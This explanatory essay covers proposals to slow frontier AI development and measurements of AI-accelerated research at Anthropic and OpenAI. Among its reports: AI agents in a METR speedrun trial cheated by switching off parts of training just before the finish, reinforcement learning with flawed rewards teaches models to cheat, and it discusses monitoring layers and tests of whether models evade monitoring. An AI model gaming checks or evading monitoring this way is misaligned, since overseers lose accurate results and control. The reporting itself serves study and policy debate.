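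Postponing a training run affects research more directly, but only some of it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller experiments continue. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a run postponed by six weeks will be about 14% more efficient (3^(6/52) ≈ 1.14). The next model would arrive later but be slightly better. Moving staff may have a longer-lasting effect. Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical employees from capability teams to safety and security and is moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capability researchers.

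### What a waiting period would do to an explosion

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to the feedback loop itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers it far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of AI would take the company past the point of control, in which case six waits would delay that point by a total of 84 days.

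The earlier example of ever shorter training runs also had six generations, which took 26.6 months in total. The table adds one wait to each generation.

| Wait per generation | Six generations together | Sixth generation alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 months | 12 days |
| 14 days | 29.4 months | 26 days |
| 60 days | 38.4 months | 72 days |
| 90 days | 44.3 months | 102 days |

A wait has little effect on the early generations but a large effect on the last ones, when AI is most capable and people have the least time to react. Any fixed minimum wait also rules out a singularity under Ord's condition. The real delay would be shorter than the table shows because the previous model could continue the research during the wait. A company could reduce the number of waits by training fewer models with larger jumps between them, which would give researchers fewer chances to notice a problem.

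Amodei hopes that slowing down could add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. A one-year delay would take about four waits of 90 days or 26 waits of 14 days. But Anthropic has not adopted the 90-day wait on its own.

### Limits on capability

OpenAI's proposal could in principle slow progress much more, because it sets a condition instead of a date. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise those limits as safety methods improve. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. To pass the first limit, developers would have to show that people can still monitor what their models do.

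The proposal lacks many of the details that would make it binding. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, it doesn't specify the level of the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

OpenAI would measure capability mainly by how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December that he was eager to work on shared measures but that limits based on text prediction had serious flaws. In one of his examples, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3, with a loss of 0.876 against 0.902, but has a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could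 push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach models to cheat. He would add capability benchmarks, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the companies, and a waiting period before companies use a model internally.

OpenAI also wants other evaluations, so the two companies disagree mainly about how much weight to give prediction error. Prediction error is difficult to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently, but Microsoft has shown that it is possible. Thezvi reports that Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own evaluation text, divided in the same way, and that the model scored close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

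### What the law requires

Binding rules for frontier models mostly require developers to assess and disclose risks rather than get permission before training. California's SB 53, for example, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident because of the threshold.

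Anthropic wants to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then in about two years developers will need a tenth of the compute to reach the same ability (log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1). Many models that the lower threshold covers today would then have equally capable successors that fall below it.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an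 instruction to press ahead.

Amodei's proposed law would go much further. It would let government or licensed private testers block internal training as well as release, so a company could not avoid the rules by not releasing its model. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but doubts that risk reports and audits would restrain a company that wanted to satisfy only the letter of the law.

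Such a law has become more likely since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) notes that it would still need Trump's signature. If he vetoed it, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

The EU has instead postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). These requirements cover uses such as hiring and medical devices, so postponing them makes adoption easier but has little direct effect on frontier research.

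In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office proposes an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Britain would pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. An agreement on principles would not delay a training run unless governments turned it into rules.

### Public opposition

Voters can slow AI by supporting laws that restrict it or opposing the data centres it needs. In the 2026 US midterm campaign, candidates of both parties attacked AI over job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. The publication Transformer found that AI seemed to decide votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Local votes still matter for data centres because local authorities often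 control permits and land use.

If one county refuses a data centre, the developer can look for another site. Widespread refusals would slow the growth of computing power, much as a shortage of electricity would. But chips already installed would keep running, so the refusals would have little effect on a software intelligence explosion that had already begun.

Pressure on companies' research would have to come through national politics. After the Axios report, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act (quoted in International Business Times, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*). The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that business loses influence over an issue as voters come to care more about it (cited in UA.News, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*). If he is right, public alarm could produce stricter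 rules than the companies want.

### Whether the time is worth its cost

Amodei's best argument for slowing down is that researchers can now use the time. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that period had little ability to act coherently in the world or deceive people. Today's models show many of the failures that safety researchers need to study. Häggström argues that merely slowing down is too dangerous because nobody knows how near the point of no return is. In his view, a company on course to cause a catastrophe should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

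Delay also harms people if it postpones medical advances. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A company that stops alone may also achieve nothing. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team, describes colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people would take their place if they left.

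Amodei rejects a full pause because of competition, AI's benefits and his belief that AI can be built safely. thezvi finds that belief poorly supported, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. If he would, his main objection is competition, which an agreement could remove. Otherwise, even a perfectly enforced agreement would not settle the dispute about benefits and safety.

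### Rivals, accidents and agreements

Companies that delay for long risk losing their lead to competitors. Amodei notes that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. If Chinese companies did not wait, and each 90-day wait shortened the American lead by 90 days, two to four waits would eliminate it. This is why he also wants tighter export controls on chips.

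The American and Chinese governments have shown little interest in slowing down. Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. American companies may not be free to slow down together, since a court could treat their agreement as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for restraint.

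Still, competition did not prevent OpenAI's pause or Anthropic's delay. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced its measures, but it also received a favourable broker's rating and was added to a major share index that day. Companies therefore seem able to withstand delays of a few weeks, but no leading company has yet shown that it would give up its position for a longer one.

An accident could change that. The Hugging Face incident did little damage, yet it helped persuade Amodei, and the September accord calls for companies to prevent similar intrusions. A disaster with many victims would put far more pressure on governments. Their response might still not slow the research, for instance if they banned public access to the strongest models but let companies keep using them internally.

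An agreement that each side could verify would remove much of the fear of falling behind. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a yearly cap on the growth of AI capability and an international agency to inspect developers and track their use of compute and energy. Tracking single training runs would no longer be enough. On McCandlish's figures and the earlier assumptions about chip speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days, less than 0.2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

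A software intelligence explosion would be harder to hide, since it would also need chips to run millions of AI researchers and their experiments. Inspectors could watch the largest data centres and place evaluators inside the companies. But thezvi reports that AI companies already give evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets, and rival states would have even more secrets to protect. So far, the United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could warn each side of an accident but does not limit what either may train.

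## What measurements of AI-assisted AI research show

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR, an outside evaluator, examine how it develops its models. METR wanted to learn whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck was about to end it. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* a week after the examination ended.

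### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR saw the benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 staff, according to the long excerpts that thezvi reproduces. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is also that the pace of progress has doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

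METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it is much less sure what did. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In the assessment itself, METR adds that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because, given diminishing returns, some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one.

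METR found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. No other outside group has been able to examine the question so directly. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its final view. Nobody else can check that view, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defends the removal by arguing that details of what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap.

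The index covers only well-specified tasks, which Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes as tasks that software or a language model can grade. Weak research judgement, or a lack of skills that AI can learn only in the real world, would hardly affect the scores. The index could reveal only limits that slow progress on gradable tasks, such as a shortage of compute or of new algorithms.

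The earlier pace may also be a poor baseline. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of the period. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. A jump of this size has happened before without much help from AI. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as earlier models, a change that began when companies adopted new training methods.

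Some evidence suggests that METR's figure is too low. Several growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and the index has at times understated gains in real use. An earlier Anthropic estimate of 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR added the newest unreleased models.

### Twelvefold gains and a doubling

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains for themselves. In informal polls and interviews, users of the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That was double the figure from a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast.

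Self-reported speedups from AI have been badly wrong before. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The models of that time were much weaker, so the trial doesn't show how AI affects programmers now, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

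Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one plain reading of this claim, which it considers very unlikely to be true: losing AI would hurt the company as much as if every technical employee did everything, including meetings and thinking, at a quarter of their usual speed. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) similarly found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

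Counts of finished work avoid this problem, but they don't by themselves show whether the work other than coding is already a bottleneck. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge 8 times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa argues that this plausibly means each researcher is more than twice as productive. The eightfold increase fits two explanations. AI may make coding at least 23 times faster while extra code is worth little without other work, so researchers spend the time they save on that other work, which is already a bottleneck. Or AI may speed up coding much less and extra code may be very valuable, in which case the other work isn't yet a bottleneck.

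A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company. Suppose, as Forethought does, that software and compute each contributed half of past progress, and set the past pace to 1. If compute contributed no more than before, software's contribution rose 2.8 times, from 0.5 to 1.4. AI accounts for 80% of that 0.9 increase, or 0.72, so without AI software would have contributed 0.68. On these assumptions, AI made software progress about 2.1 times as fast (1.4 / 0.68).

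A twelvefold gain would produce that result under very different assumptions about bottlenecks. The table uses the earlier formula for research effort, with thinking and experimental compute weighted equally and compute held fixed.

| ρ | Pace with 12 times the thinking | Pace with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 2.6 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 3.0 times | 32 times |
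| 0 | 3.5 times | no ceiling |

The middle column runs only from 1.8 to 3.5, while METR's own range for overall progress runs from 1.3 to 3. A measurement this imprecise can't distinguish a company that has nearly reached its ceiling from one that has no ceiling. An observer would therefore expect to find "no evidence of bottlenecks" at this stage in either case, unless the redacted data are much more precise than the published data.

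A doubling also doesn't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, that would require each additional index point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A 2.1-fold increase spread over 16 points is less than 5% per point, and Anthropic's newest models have gained more than 16 points, which makes the increase per point even smaller. The loop would then be at least three times too weak, between those economists' first calibration and Naam's estimate. It could still strengthen as AI takes over more of the work.

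### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI publishes more about its research than Anthropic does. *Research acceleration* reports that the share of tasks OpenAI's agents complete without help rose between March and October 2026. It went from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table adds two figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

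| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

An Amdahl-type limit should appear first in AI-assisted AI research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) relays OpenAI's view that hard-to-automate tasks could constrain progress as they take up more of researchers' time. The low figure for environments matters most for the supply of reinforcement learning exercises. Experiments per active experimenter nevertheless reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also added compute, so the record can't show whether agents reduce the need for compute.

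People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, pretraining researchers described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. The teams for later training stages and safety monitoring still named only ideas that came from people. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last long.

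Naam reads the same records as evidence that AI still has far to go. He estimates that the time horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, close to his earlier figure, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted.

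The gap is real, but its size depends on the success rate used as the threshold. OpenAI's agents succeed on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so their horizon at 50% success would be roughly two hours. A researcher who can check the result quickly gains a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time. OpenAI also warns that researchers change what they delegate as models improve. The success rate understates progress if they delegate harder tasks, and overstates it if they learn to pick tasks that suit the agents.

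A survey of 101 research staff indirectly estimated the value of frontier coding agents by asking how much of their team's compute or, in a separate question, its headcount they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount. If losing 30% of its compute reduces a team's output by at most 30%, the agents raise output by no more than a factor of 1 / 0.7, or 1.43.

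Both answers together also say something about the weight of compute. Let research effort be *K*^α · *L*^(1 − α), where *K* is compute and *L* is labour. Two sacrifices of equal value then imply

0.7^α = 0.6^(1 − α)

which gives α ≈ 0.59 and a gain from agents of about 1.23. Compute would carry more weight than staff, close to the two thirds that Cunningham and colleagues' cost figures suggested. The medians come from hypothetical questions, and few people like to trade away colleagues, so the agents may be worth more than this. Still, a gain of 1.2 to 1.4 is a long way from twelvefold, and it comes from people who use these agents every day. In another poll at the company, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model.

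### What pretraining loss can reveal

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss covers a longer period. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

*L* = −(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability given to token *i*. If every *p*ᵢ were 1, the loss would be zero. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce the company's groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that the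 company keeps out of training.

Cotra and Denain's finding that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 is more surprising than it sounds. The usual scaling law is

*L* = *E* + *k* · *C*^(−*a*)

where *C* is effective compute, *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and *k* and *a* are constants. Each tenfold increase in *C* removes the same fraction of the avoidable loss, *L* − *E*, so steady growth in effective compute should make the loss fall ever more slowly. A sevenfold faster fall would require the growth rate of effective compute to rise by more than a factor of seven.

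Much of that factor probably comes from a weak baseline, since OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Ord suspects a measurement artefact. One possible cause, which thezvi mentions, is that the figures may not correct for a change GPT-4o brought in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, and the change would hide some of the progress made before 2026. thezvi doubts that an artefact explains the curve, but OpenAI concedes that it held out only a small amount of text.

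Acceleration factors from different measures are hard to compare for the same reason:

| Measure | Recent pace divided by earlier pace | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 | Anthropic before October 2025 |
| OpenAI's capability index | 1.2 | Epoch AI's trend since late 2024 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | about 7 | OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 |

The middle figure comes from OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, which has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's estimate. Measurements from one company thus show both the smallest and the largest acceleration. The results differ partly because loss ignores reinforcement learning, an objection raised by Kaplan, who also considers loss easy to game.

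Loss is a good way to detect a data wall or diminishing returns in pretraining, since either would flatten the loss curve, and so far the curve has steepened. It is a poor guide to how much further loss can fall, because nobody knows the floor, *E*. A drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 25% of the avoidable loss if *E* is 0.3, but 48% if *E* is 0.6. OpenAI expects the curve to flatten near the floor even while small gains in prediction bring larger gains in ability, so a future plateau in loss would not by itself mean AI had stopped improving.

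### Agents that work without people

The clearest signs of a limit come from tests in which agents do research alone. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement, counting spending on labour, experiments and running the AI. Agents achieve more than humans on budgets smaller than this and less on larger ones.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two leading contributors and used an AI model to estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that people need roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, which costs about $2,500 at $150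 an hour, but it stresses that these estimates are uncertain.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 a run to improve a record from March 2026. Their estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%. At METR's rate, $10,000 spent on people should buy an improvement of about 4%. The agents had steeply diminishing returns, finding cheap improvements first and then gaining little from additional spending.

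The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project, but most only adjusted existing settings. In several runs the agents also cheated, for example by switching off parts of training just before the finish. The trial therefore showed two of the limits, a shortage of good new ideas and the need for careful checking. It could not show whether compute for near-frontier experiments is scarce, because each training run takes less than two minutes.

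The trial's result may be a poor guide to the end of 2026, because METR did not test Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or anything later, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. The trial also left out people and AI working together, which is how Anthropic gets most of its acceleration. An agent that adds little on its own can still be useful to someone who decides which of its ideas to pursue. In a March study summarised in its *Notes*, METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard test. This is a serious problem if an agent works unsupervised, but a much smaller one if a programmer reviews the code anyway.

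### What forecasters expected

Several well-informed forecasters expected less acceleration than METR found. thezvi reports that METR's own team did not expect a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted one of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more. On thezvi's reading, a twofold speed-up came several months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario.

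The same scenario erred in the opposite direction on autonomy. By Naam's calculation, it overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. Both errors make sense if AI can speed up research without working alone for long. People can divide a project into short tasks, give AI the ones it does well and fix its failures. The inability to carry out long projects has therefore been less of a bottleneck than forecasters assumed, at least while there are enough people to divide the work and fix the failures.

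Work that still needs people becomes a bottleneck once those people are the slowest part of the research. OpenAI met its goal of an automated research "intern" in September 2026 and aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the last tasks will be automated as quickly as the first. OpenAI's task records are the best public test of that assumption because they would show whether success on the hardest kinds of work catches up with success on the rest.
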